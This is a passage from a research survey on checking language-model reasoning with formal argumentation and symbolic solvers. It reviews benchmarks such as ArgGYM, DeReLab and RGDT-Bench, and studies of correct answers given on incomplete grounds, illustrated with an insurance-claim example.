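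Henselmans and colleagues kept commitment stability out of the failure count for this reason, but their other scores may still penalise concessions. A defence that narrows its original claim can lose marks for grounds and sufficiency, and the rubric has no criterion for whether the narrowing was justified. Stability and overall sufficiency correlated at 0.49, though this may partly be because one judge's general impression affected both scores. They also searched for phrases such as "you're right" and found none in 96.7% of defences, which left too few explicit concessions to tell good ones from evasive ones.

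Insurance files with known answers would allow a direct test. Researchers could prepare two versions of each file, one with a valid waiver and one with a waiver from a different policy, and ask the same question about both. A good model would withdraw the argument from lateness only in the first version. Researchers could then measure separately how often the model accepts justified objections and how often it accepts unjustified ones, like the hits and false alarms of a step checker.

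CHAL can reward an agent for withdrawing a weak claim. It calculates the strength of the agent's overall thesis as the average strength of its claims multiplied by n ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of claims. Suppose an insurer's case for rejection rests on two claims, excluded damage with a strength of 0.9 and lateness, which the waiver has reduced to 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the thesis has a strength of 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33. Withdrawing the lateness claim leaves one claim at 0.9 and raises the thesis's strength to 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45.

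The same formula would also give a higher result when a reason that still has some force is dropped. If lateness had a strength of 0.4, keeping it would give 0.43, which is less than the 0.45 without it. Yet a second independent ground for rejection, even a fairly weak one, does not make the first weaker.

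## Tests with a symbolic solver of how models build and judge argument graphs

In most of the questioning studies, a language model decided whether an argument had survived the objections to it. A symbolic solver, a program that applies fixed rules to formulas or graphs, can make that decision exactly if it has the argument graph. This splits the work into extraction, which turns text into arguments, attacks, supports and base scores, and evaluation, in which the solver determines which arguments stand. If the solver has no bugs and its rules suit the task, a wrong verdict comes from an error in extraction.

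A wrong graph can still produce a right verdict. Suppose that in the insurance case the person who signed the waiver had no authority, so lateness (A) is a good reason to reject the claim. In the correct graph, the waiver attacks A and the missing authority attacks the waiver. If a model has an independent 70% chance of finding each attack, it extracts the full graph 49% of the time. But the solver's verdict on A is right 79% of the time, because it is wrong only when the model finds the first attack and misses the second. Tests that score only final verdicts can therefore make extraction look better than it is.

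### What the arguments add to an ArgLLM's verdict

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* compares ArgLLMs with three ways of asking a language model alone. ArgLLMs compute a claim's strength from arguments that the model writes and scores. The other three methods ask the model for a true-or-false answer, for a confidence between 0 and 100, or for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The claims covered common misconceptions, general knowledge and medical exam questions, and half of them were true.

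The next table gives the published accuracies for graphs with one supporter and one attacker, averaged over 22 combinations of model and data set. The last column shows the strongest model tested.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o on medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answer | 67% | 85% |
| Confidence | 66% | 82% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 85% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at the model's own estimate | 67% | 83% |
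| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 61% | 74% |

The arguments add almost nothing to the model's own confidence in the claim. When the claim's starting score is 0.5, so that only the arguments count, accuracy drops by more than 5 percentage points. Larger graphs, with a supporter and an attacker for each of the first two arguments, do not consistently help.

The advantage of an ArgLLM is that users can contest its graph. But in the more accurate version, much of the result depends on the claim's starting score, which nothing in the graph explains. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) aim to let users contest more than one decision at a time. Their system, ArgEval, reuses graphs built from policy documents, so correcting a shared graph can also change how later cases are decided.

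The original method still did worse than direct answers when tested with a newer model. Han and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of 2,186 cases from six collections of debates and discussions, for example which side won over the audience. Direct answers were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for an ArgLLM with a neutral starting score.

Han and colleagues' own system, Qnt-Arg, reached 78.4% accuracy. It writes arguments from each speaker's viewpoint and takes the claim's starting score from a separate model, Perplexity Decider, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Perplexity Decider alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the graph added 1.4 percentage points. The arguments helped most when Perplexity Decider had low confidence. When its confidence was at least 80%, they corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

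This experiment also compared verdicts from a formula and a language model on the same graphs. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the graph, the scores and the starting score, its verdicts were 75.1% accurate, about 3 points below the formula's, which is a reason to leave evaluation to a program.

In fact-checking, there were often no attacks between passages for the solver to resolve. Han and colleagues had a model score the credibility of retrieved passages, and let the more credible of two contradictory passages attack the other. The grounded extension contained every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the data set. In all six settings they tried, ArgRAG, an older system that computes a claim's strength from a graph of the passages, did worse than giving the passages directly to the model.

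### Training a model with the computed verdict

An ArgLLM uses whatever scores its language model gives. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues train the model to produce arguments and scores that lead to better verdicts in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026). Their system calls a claim false if its strength is at most 1/3, true if it is at least 2/3, and uncertain in between. Every claim starts with a strength of 0.5, so the verdict depends entirely on the arguments.

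To train the scorer, they set a target strength for each claim: 1 if true, 0 if false and 0.5 if uncertain. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change to each argument's score would affect the claim's strength, and adjust the scorer accordingly.

The model that writes the arguments learns from a reward. A correct verdict earns 100 points, and the reward falls steadily as the strength moves away from the correct range. For a true claim, a strength of 0.5 earns 50 points and a strength of 0 earns −100. Text that the program cannot split into arguments earns −1,000.

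All the systems in the next table use Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The first test set has equal numbers of true, false and uncertain claims. The second, AVeriTeC, has 1,746 real-world claims, and its column averages the accuracies for the three labels. Guessing would score 33% on both.

| System | Balanced claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, best training method for each set | 65.9% | 48.5% |
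| Arguments and scores both untrained | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Only the arguments trained | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Only the scores trained | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Both trained | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Training the scorer makes the argumentative system competitive with direct answers. Training the writer helps much less, and combining the two gives less than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because the scorer was trained on a different writer's arguments.

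Freedman and colleagues also tested whether each scorer ranked arguments of decreasing quality in the expected order, using an agreement score where 1 is perfect. The untrained scorer reached 0.88, while the scorer with the best verdicts on the balanced claims reached only 0.71. When they also trained that scorer to rank arguments correctly and to score paraphrases alike, agreement rose to 0.92, but accuracy on the balanced claims fell to 58.4%. A user who reads a score as a measure of argument quality may therefore be misled, even though the verdict follows exactly from the scores.

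### ARGORA and the effect of removing an argument

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) chooses between several answers instead of testing one claim. Three copies of a model act as experts, each proposing an answer and arguing about the others' proposals. A coordinating model gives the arguments base scores. The program drops arguments that are too similar to ones already in the graph, which reduces the risk of counting a paraphrase as a second reason. It then computes the strength of each answer with a formula, DF-QuAD by default, and chooses the strongest.

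The program tests which arguments mattered by removing one link at a time and recomputing the result. The earlier claim, with a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.7 and an attacker at 0.6, has a strength of 0.55. Its strength would be 0.20 without the supporter and 0.85 without the attacker, so the supporter contributes +0.35 and the attacker −0.30. A link is decisive if removing it changes the winning answer. This test shows how the formula used the arguments, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote them.

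With GPT-4o-mini in every role, ARGORA beat the best baseline on four of seven benchmarks, by 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points. It tied on one and trailed by about half a point on two, which covered medicine and graduate-level science. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where ARGORA scored 88.2% and the best baseline scored 82.6%.

The baselines were rather weak. Two of them took a majority vote over three answers, but all the experiments used a temperature of 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. The vote also matched only the number of experts, not the extra arguments they wrote. Jin and colleagues made a more informative comparison within ARGORA, between the answer with the highest base score before the discussion was counted and the answer that won afterwards. On six of the seven benchmarks, the argument graph changed more answers from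 wrong to right than from right to wrong.

### Turning the reasoning into a logic program

LLM-ASPIC+, a system from 2025, uses a non-numerical argument graph. A language model extracts the rules and their priorities, and an ASPIC+ component resolves conflicts between the rules. According to Han and colleagues, the grounded extension then guides a language model that gives the final answer. The ASPIC+ evaluation is exact, but the last model can still misinterpret its result or fail to use it.

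In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026), a model translates problems into answer set programming, a logic in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. This suits a time limit that can be waived better than VeriCoT's first-order logic. The model revises the program using the solver's feedback, but a program that runs can still contain a misread clause.

ValidArgLLM, described in Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification*, uses a logic program to check an answer a model has already given. The model writes down its knowledge and the facts of the case as strict and defeasible rules. A solver then tests whether the answer survives the counterarguments. For example, if the model diagnoses gout but the rules favour immune arthritis, the system marks the diagnosis as unconfirmed.

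Galitsky built three test sets of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and inserted incompatible facts into half of the pairs in each. The table gives the F1 for detecting those pairs. The last row shows a baseline that flags every pair, which has 100% recall, 50% precision and therefore an F1 of 0.67.

| Checker | General knowledge | Medicine | Everyday inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
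| GPT-5 with ValidArgLLM | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| The same, with weights from sentence structure | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 did worse than a trivial checker that flags everything. ValidArgLLM scores much higher than GPT-5, but only moderately higher than the trivial checker on two sets and barely higher on the third. Galitsky puts the natural rate of such errors in the source data below 1%, so a much larger share of the flags would be false alarms in ordinary use.

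Each clause's weight depends on its role in the sentence, with main points weighted above supporting details. ValidArgLLM turns main points into strict rules and details into defeasible ones. But a main point isn't necessarily certain. In "The insurer should reject the claim because it arrived late", the main point is the conclusion, which the waiver might defeat. If the program treats that conclusion as strict, no objection can defeat it.

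### Errors in extracted graphs

Some extraction errors are easy to catch. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) inserted structural faults into graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts. The faults included missing fields, links to nonexistent arguments and sets of arguments that support each other in a circle. Gemini 3.7 Flash found 93% to 100% of each kind of fault in all three runs. An ordinary program finds all of them in about a millisecond, while the model took nearly three seconds.

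The model was less reliable on correct graphs. It objected to 11 of the 112, and for about 6% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. False objections were more common in graphs with an exception (13.8%) than in those without (5.6%), partly because the model mistook some exceptions for supporting premises. This weakness is important when checking arguments like A, which depend entirely on an exception.

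The same model then filled in the argument schemes for these texts. In 24 of the 112 graphs, it used at least one label that is not a scheme, such as "undercutter_argument". Neither checker was set up to detect this, because Bąba and Chudziak had not listed the permitted labels in advance. The model never used an invalid value in fields where they had listed the permitted ones.

A graph can pass all these checks and still misrepresent the text. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic et al., 2025) tested whether four models from 2024 could recover the links in a debate. The models received numbered arguments in the order people made them and had to identify which attacked or supported which. A link counted only if both ends and its type were right. On short online debates, averaging 13 arguments, the models reached an F1 of 0.31 without examples and 0.71 with three worked examples. On two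 acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39 and 33 arguments, the best averages were 0.56 and 0.54.

Current models would probably do better, but the test was easier than reading a raw reasoning chain, because somebody had already separated the arguments. The Gemini models that drew ReasoningFlow's graphs of reasoning chains also scored only 0.65 on links.

### ArgGYM: evaluation without a solver

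A solver can also check a model's answers when the model does the evaluation itself. ArgGYM, the benchmark by Deveci and colleagues, contains 1,440 problems in twelve tasks. Six tasks involve analysis, such as determining the status of each claim or predicting what changes after new information. In the other six, the model must change the set of rules and facts to get a required result, for instance by adding an argument that rescues a defeated claim. An ASPIC+ program checks every answer. A separately written program gave the same result for every stored claim status, which is good evidence that the reference answers are reliable.

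#### A defeat-diagnosis problem

In one task, the model receives a claim that does not stand and must identify where its support fails and which defeaters are responsible. In a made-up example for the insurance case, the target claim is "The insurer should close the file".

1. The claim arrived late, so the insurer should reject it.
2. The insurer should reject the claim, so it should close the file.
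3. The insurer waived the limit, so rule 1 does not apply.
4. A junior clerk signed the waiver, so rule 3 does not apply.
5. A manager had given the clerk written authority, so rule 4 does not apply.
6. The policyholder has appealed, so rule 2 does not apply.
7. The policyholder has withdrawn the appeal, so rule 6 does not apply.

All the facts are undisputed, and every "so" is defeasible. Nothing attacks the arguments from the manager's authority (5) and the withdrawn appeal (7), so both stand. Argument 5 defeats the objection about the clerk (4), which reinstates the waiver, and argument 7 defeats the objection from the appeal (6).

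The waiver therefore defeats the step from lateness to rejection, so everything built on that step fails too. The correct diagnosis is that support fails at rule 1 because of the waiver. The appeal also attacks the target, at a closer point, but it doesn't cause the failure because its own attacker is undefeated. The manager's authority matters only because it defends the waiver. A model that gives the right step but also names the appeal gets most of the graph right, but its answer is not fully correct.

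#### Results by model and problem

The next table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved completely, using its best reasoning setting. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models, but no Claude or proprietary OpenAI models. Problems at higher levels have longer derivations, more attackers and defenders, and more distractions.

| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 | Last link | Weakest link |
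|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 88.1 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9 | 76.7 | 49.6 | 70.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 50.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3 | 58.8 | 26.2 | 50.1 | 28.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.4 | 40.6 | 10.2 | 31.1 | 13.6 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was close to perfect on several tasks but solved only 57.5% of the defeat-diagnosis problems, although its average partial credit on them was 93.6 out of 100. Deveci and colleagues reviewed failed analysis answers from 20 model configurations and found that 83% contained at least one wrong judgment. Only 0.1% were correct answers in the wrong layout, so formatting does not explain such gaps.

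Complete answers become rare much faster than partial credit falls. When Qwen3.5 27B had to give the status of several claims, it solved 72.5% of the problems at levels 1 to 5 and 10% at levels 11 to 15, while its partial credit fell from 95 to 85. Getting 85% of the statuses right is not enough to check a reasoning chain if the verdict depends on a step in the other 15%. Mistakes in this task were associated with longer derivations and with claims that remain undecided, not with the number of claims.

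Most models did worse when the weakest-link rule decided conflicts than when the last-link rule did, perhaps because weakest link requires looking through the whole argument. One exception was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 73% of defeat-diagnosis problems under weakest link and 28% under last link.

The two sets also contain different problems, so the table does not isolate the effect of the rule. Deveci and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving Qwen3.5 4B the same problems under both rules. On 60 weakest-link problems about claim statuses, its success rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7% when they switched the rule to last link. On 60 last-link problems, it fell from 23.3% to 20% when they switched to weakest link, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

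#### Training on solver-checked answers

Deveci and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5 4B on new problems, with rewards from the same ASPIC+ program. Success on a separate set of 1,440 problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. At levels 13 to 15, which were harder than any in training, it rose from 6.2% to 38.4%.

Most of the improvement was in constructing changes, where success rose from 24.4% to 80%, compared with a rise from 16.4% to 26.6% in analysis. A checker of reasoning chains mostly needs analysis, so the headline figure overstates the benefit for this purpose. The model also had little to learn from on weakest-link problems that asked for new preferences, because the program rewarded only 1 of 2,480 attempts in training. The trained model still solved none of these problems.

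The skill carried over only slightly to other tests. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points on three benchmarks of revisable reasoning and did not change on two others. It fell by 2 points on the yes-or-no questions about revisable reasoning in another benchmark, LogicBench.

### Resistance to unwelcome evidence

Models may also fail to update a conclusion after reading an objection. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with conversations about invented things such as "Kitylu", so that a model cannot rely on memorised facts. Each conversation states some general rules and a hypothesis, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model says whether the hypothesis now follows. In conversations about default rules, it also says whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. A program computes the correct answers.

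Sadhu and colleagues took cases where a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a defeating one. With default rules, GPT-5.1 was right after only 3.5% of defeating facts, 94 percentage points below its accuracy after supporting facts. The gap was 9 points for Gemma-4-31B and 67 points for Qwen3-32B, but only 1 point when Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering.

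They call this confirmation bias, but a model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 100 points without favouring its earlier beliefs. GPT-5.1 is less extreme, with a gap of only 25 points in conversations about categories and their members. Still, comparing cases in which the earlier answer was "no" and the new fact calls for "yes" would help separate favouring earlier beliefs from favouring "yes".

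Some models identified objections correctly but did not revise their conclusions. GPT-5-mini correctly identified 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis after only 20% of them. In the insurance case, this would be like accepting that the waiver weakens the argument from lateness but still rejecting the claim as late. A reply such as "this weakens my argument" is therefore poor evidence that the model has revised its conclusion.

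Even the recognition depended on the order of the questions. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling defeating facts fell from 97% to 26% when the researchers asked about the fact's effect before asking about the hypothesis. A solver avoids this problem because it recomputes every conclusion whenever the graph changes.

### Ranking the arguments in a debate

Sanayei and colleagues also asked their four models to rank the arguments in each debate by logical strength, taking account of attacks and supports. They compared these rankings with the ones that QuAD, the formula from which DF-QuAD developed, computed from the true graph. The models received only the text. On the short online debates, the average rank correlation was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 when the prompt included three examples with step-by-step analysis. For *Twelve Angry Men*, the best average was 0.35.

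The models relied partly on the order in which the arguments appeared. Sanayei and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3 70B after rearranging the arguments but keeping the links between them, which leaves QuAD's ranking unchanged. With the best prompt, the correlation between the model's ranking and QuAD's on the online debates fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

However, a model can judge arguments well and still disagree with QuAD, because the study gave every argument a base score of 0.5. A false argument therefore ranked level with a true one if nobody had attacked or supported either. A model that correctly ranked the false argument lower would agree less with QuAD. The low correlations show that these models did not reproduce QuAD's formula from the text, but they do not show that the models' rankings were worse than QuAD's.

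### From synthetic problems to real chains

ArgGYM and DeReLab state the rules and exceptions explicitly, which makes exact marking possible but removes much of the work of checking a real chain of reasoning. The model does not have to notice a waiver on page 12 of a file, decide whether "may reject" means "must reject", or supply a premise that the writer left out, so a model that solves every synthetic problem could still fail at all three.

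A low score on synthetic problems is a reason for concern, but it does not establish that a model will do badly with ordinary text. Deveci and colleagues compared 12 model configurations on ArgGYM and other benchmarks of revisable reasoning. The ArgGYM rankings correlated strongly with those from one benchmark in everyday language (0.82) but had a weak negative correlation with those from another (−0.38). Familiar content may help a model in some cases and lead it to ignore the stated rules in others.

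Real files with reference graphs drawn by people would make it possible to measure extraction and evaluation separately. Researchers could compare four combinations against the reference verdict:

| | A solver evaluates the graph | A model evaluates the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Reference graph | Gives the reference verdict | Measures evaluation errors |
| Graph extracted by a model | Measures extraction errors | Measures both together |

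Han and colleagues' comparison of the formula with DeepSeek-V4-Flash covers the bottom row, but without reference graphs it cannot measure how much the extraction reduced accuracy. The reference graphs would also have to include objections that are in the file but missing from the chain.

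## Correct answers with incomplete grounds

In the insurance case, a chain that rejects the claim only for lateness reaches the right verdict, so checking the answer finds no problem. Checking each step against the earlier ones also finds no problem, because no step mentions the waiver. Process reward models and Hard2Verify likewise evaluate only the steps a model wrote, and the TRACE score goes up when the chain leaves the waiver out.

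To detect a missing ground, a checker needs information on which grounds the decision requires. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supplies this information for "rule-governed decision tasks", in which a model applies written rules to the facts of a case. Its opening example closely resembles the insurance case. Two reasoning chains correctly reject a claim, but one relies on a missed deadline despite a valid waiver, while the other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage.

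Zhao and colleagues use *warrant* more broadly than Toulmin does, to mean all the stated support for a decision. A response has *warrant completeness* if it states all the required grounds in a way that is consistent with a reference.

### The cases and the responses

The benchmark has 452 cases of four kinds:

| Task | Example of a decision | What the response must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Can someone reclaim VAT on a computer bought for private use? | The answer to the question |
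| Contract | Does the contract support a list of statements about confidential information? | Two to six conditions |
| Regulation | Does a person meet the conditions of an administrative rule? | One to seven conditions |
| Transaction | Does a basketball team's deal comply with the league's labour agreement? | Whether the deal as a whole complies |

Zhao and colleagues present the evidence in up to three ways. The first gives the model only the relevant facts and rules. The second adds passages that look relevant but do not affect the decision, and the third uses longer excerpts from the original contract or rule manual. Only the contract and transaction cases come in all three forms. Six open models answered each of the 904 prompts 16 times, producing 86,784 responses.

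### Five checks on each response

GPT-5.6 Sol first extracts from each chain which conditions the model judged, which rules and evidence it used, and how it combined the judgments. It is instructed not to correct mistakes or fill gaps. It also doesn't see the reference or the separately submitted decision, so it cannot use them to supply a missing ground. An ordinary program then compares the extracted claims with the reference.

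The next table shows the five checks applied by hand to two chains for the insurance case. Suppose the reference requires judgments on the time limit, including the waiver, and on whether the policy covers the damage. The first chain contains only the argument from lateness. In the second, the waiver means the limit no longer applies, but the claim fails because the surveyor's report shows damage that the policy excludes.

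| Check | Requirement | Lateness only | Waiver and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Each judgment uses the rules that govern it | Fails: ignores the rule on waivers and the exclusion | Passes |
| Condition | The chain states the right judgment on every required condition | Fails: treats the limit as binding and does not assess coverage | Passes |
| Evidence | Material in the file supports each judgment | Fails: uses neither the waiver nor the surveyor's report | Passes |
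| Aggregation | The chain combines all the required judgments correctly, and the result matches the submitted decision | Fails: coverage plays no part | Passes |
| Outcome | The submitted decision is correct | Passes | Passes |

A response is complete if it passes all five checks against at least one accepted reference. Some references allow alternative evidence, so a model does not always have to cite a particular passage. A response with a wrong decision is never complete, because it fails the outcome check.

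### How often correct answers lacked grounds

The *correct-answer warrant gap* is the share of correct responses whose warrants are incomplete. It excludes the few responses from which the program could not extract claims. The gap averaged 40.2%.

| Model | Correct decisions | Complete warrants | Gap among correct decisions | Gap without the aggregation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
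| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |

The average depends heavily on which models are included. Without the two DeepSeek models, which got fewer than half of the decisions right, it would be 29%. More accurate models had smaller gaps, so the strongest current models might do better. But even Qwen3.5-27B left out or misstated required grounds in a quarter of its correct responses.

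Among the correct but incomplete responses, 35.9% failed at least two of the four reasoning checks. Rule use was the most common problem. When Zhao and colleagues divided each response equally among the checks it failed, rule use accounted for 36% of the failures, evidence for 25%, aggregation for 23% and condition judgments for 15%.

Longer excerpts lowered warrant completeness by an average of 6.7 percentage points compared with the same cases in their shortest form, and lowered it in 11 of 12 comparisons. Added distractions made little difference. An insurer's file is more like the longer excerpts, since the waiver may be many pages from the time limit.

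### How well evaluators detect the gaps

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether 18 existing evaluators could recognise incomplete warrants without seeing the references. Fifteen were LLM judges with a detailed rubric, and three were reward models that other researchers had trained. When the test included wrong decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest AUROC, 70.5%. But an evaluator can get part of that score by recognising wrong decisions, whose warrants are incomplete by definition.

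Among correct decisions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the highest AUROC, at 57.26%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell to 56.0%. Given 100 pairs of one complete and one incomplete response, the best evaluator would rank about 57 pairs correctly, compared with about 50 by chance.

In one regulation case, three LLM judges rated a model's reasoning too highly. A person's eligibility depended on whether their father had received treatment for a disability and had probably left the army because of it. The file said only that the father had served and lost a leg. The model wrote "He lost a leg, likely discharged", and correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient, since nothing in the file concerned treatment. The file did not support the model's guess about the discharge, yet the judges put the probability that the warrant was complete at 90% to 98%.

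Training on completeness labels made a reward model better at identifying which correct decisions had complete warrants. Zhao and colleagues trained two reward models from Qwen3.5-9B on the same responses, one to predict whether decisions were correct and the other to predict whether warrants were complete. Among correct decisions, the first reached an AUROC of 58.87% and the second reached 69.24%. Since their inputs were identical, the difference comes from the labels. The second model still misranks about 31 in 100 pairs of responses with complete and incomplete warrants.

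The weakness is easier to see when an evaluator must accept or reject each response. The next table applies the published detection rates to 100 correct decisions, 40 of which have incomplete warrants.

| Evaluator | AUROC | Incomplete warrants flagged, out of 40 | Complete warrants flagged, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, as a judge | 53.9% | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, as a judge | 57.3% | 8 | 8 |
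| Reward model trained on decisions | 58.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Reward model trained on warrants | 69.2% | 13 | 10 |

The model trained on warrants misses 27 of the 40 incomplete warrants, and only 13 of its 23 flags are correct. Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds using both correct and wrong decisions. A stricter threshold would catch more incomplete warrants, but it would also flag more complete ones.

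Choosing the best of several responses is a less demanding use. When the model trained on warrants picked one of 16 responses, 60.7% of its choices had complete warrants, compared with 51.0% for a random choice. But the model trained on decisions reached 59.5%, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two models includes zero. For this purpose, labels for the grounds add little to labels for the decisions.

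### How reliable the labels are

Three senior legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, covering every test case. Their majority judgment matched the automatic label for 627 (87.08%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.739. Agreement ranged from 79% for transactions to 98% for contracts.

The overall agreement rate is somewhat inflated because the sample included 144 wrong decisions, which both the program and the reviewers had to label incomplete. On the 576 correct decisions, the program and the reviewers agreed on 483, or 84%. If two labellers each called a random 41% of the warrants incomplete, which is the reviewers' rate for these decisions, they would agree on about 52%. The program's labels are therefore much better than chance, but they are wrong often enough to lower even a perfect evaluator's score.

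The labeling errors do not seem to cause the gap, since replacing the automatic labels with the human ones changed it by less than 2 percentage points in every task. The model trained on warrants also still outperformed the one trained on decisions, with an AUROC of 66.8% compared with 53.1%. However, the reviewers used the same references as the program, so their agreement supports the extraction and matching but not the choice of required grounds.

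### Full coverage and sufficient grounds

A short argument can be enough to establish an answer and still count as incomplete. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a contract has to satisfy three conditions, on returning, copying and retaining confidential information, and the answer is negative if it contradicts at least one of them. The model judged all three correctly and answered "negative" because the contract contradicted the condition on retention. That argument is valid, but the response failed the aggregation check because the model didn't explain the role of the other two conditions.

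The insurance case also shows the difference between the two standards:

| Grounds in the chain | Sufficient for rejection? | Complete under the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness only | No, because the waiver defeats it | No |
| Excluded damage only | Yes | No |
| The waiver and the excluded damage | Yes | Yes |

Formal argumentation applies the sufficiency standard, so the excluded damage is enough to support the answer whether or not the chain mentions the waiver. RGDT-Bench gives the first two chains the same label, although only the first contains a bad reason.

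Dropping the aggregation check lowers the average gap from 40.2% to 35.7%. The gap shrinks proportionally more for the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 24.8% to 17.5%, so the objection matters more for strong models. Some short but valid arguments would still count as incomplete, because a model that stops at the first contradicted condition also fails the condition check.

Two results suggest that such arguments explain less than half of the gap. First, only 391 of the 4,187 correct but incomplete responses left out a condition. Second, by the reviewers' labels, the gap was larger in the tasks without a list of conditions to cover (42% for policy questions and 37% for transactions) than in the tasks with one (33% for regulations and 29% for contracts). The tasks differ in other ways, but if the demand for full coverage caused most of the gap, one would expect the opposite order.

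Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the gap arose because nobody had told the models to cover everything. They asked for every condition, rule, piece of evidence and step of the decision. The average gap fell only from 40.1% to 38.1% when the models answered in ordinary prose, and to 38.8% when they filled in a form.

Whether full coverage matters depends partly on the decision. Approving a claim that must meet every condition requires a judgment on each one, so sufficient grounds must cover them all. The same applies to the answer "insufficient evidence" in the contract task, which is correct only if the contract contradicts none of the conditions. But one failed condition is enough to reject a claim, so the grounds for a rejection can be sufficient without covering the other conditions.

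Even then, covering all the grounds is useful if someone may contest the decision. A policyholder who gets the exclusion overturned will want to know whether the insurer still considers the claim late. An applicant who is told about only one of two missing documents may supply it and be turned down again.

Judging every condition also matters when the file may lack a necessary fact. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested AI systems on claims for benefits. When the file was complete, four of them correctly decided 75% to 91% of eligible cases and 90% to 96% of ineligible ones. Their accuracy fell sharply when critical facts were missing and the right response was to defer. A requirement to judge every condition would at least force a system to address any condition it has no evidence for.

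An answer needs only sufficient grounds when a valid argument settles the question permanently, as in a mathematical proof. The grading instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) include a reference solution but also accept other valid approaches. For a rejected insurance claim that nobody will appeal, citing the exclusion alone would be enough. Neither standard tests whether the stated grounds caused the decision. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) investigates this for medical questions.

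### Evidence from medicine, law and mathematics

Other fields also report correct answers with faulty support, though the rates are not comparable because each study defines a fault differently.

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, gave four open models questions from the Spanish exam for doctors seeking specialty training. The models had to give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. An LLM judge compared these reasons with physicians' published commentaries, and accepted a different reason if it was clinically correct and sufficient. Even so, the models rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason in 13% to 38% of their correct answers, depending on the model. Their confidence did not indicate this. The measure requires a sound reason for rejecting every wrong option, although a doctor can know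 that one option is right without knowing exactly what is wrong with the other three.

Omissions seem to be more common than false statements in medical reasoning. The review *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that in most leading models, about 90% of reasoning steps agree with established medical knowledge, while completeness scores are generally between 70% and 80%. It also describes a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning chains.

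In other studies, correct answers tended to come with sound reasoning. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten models on records from a South African hospital and found a correlation of 0.85 between the scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning. A jury of three language models gave both scores, so a correct diagnosis may have made the reasoning look better. In German law, *BenGER* (2026) found that correct outcomes and sound application of the law to the facts usually went together, and that correct decisions based on flawed reasoning were rare.

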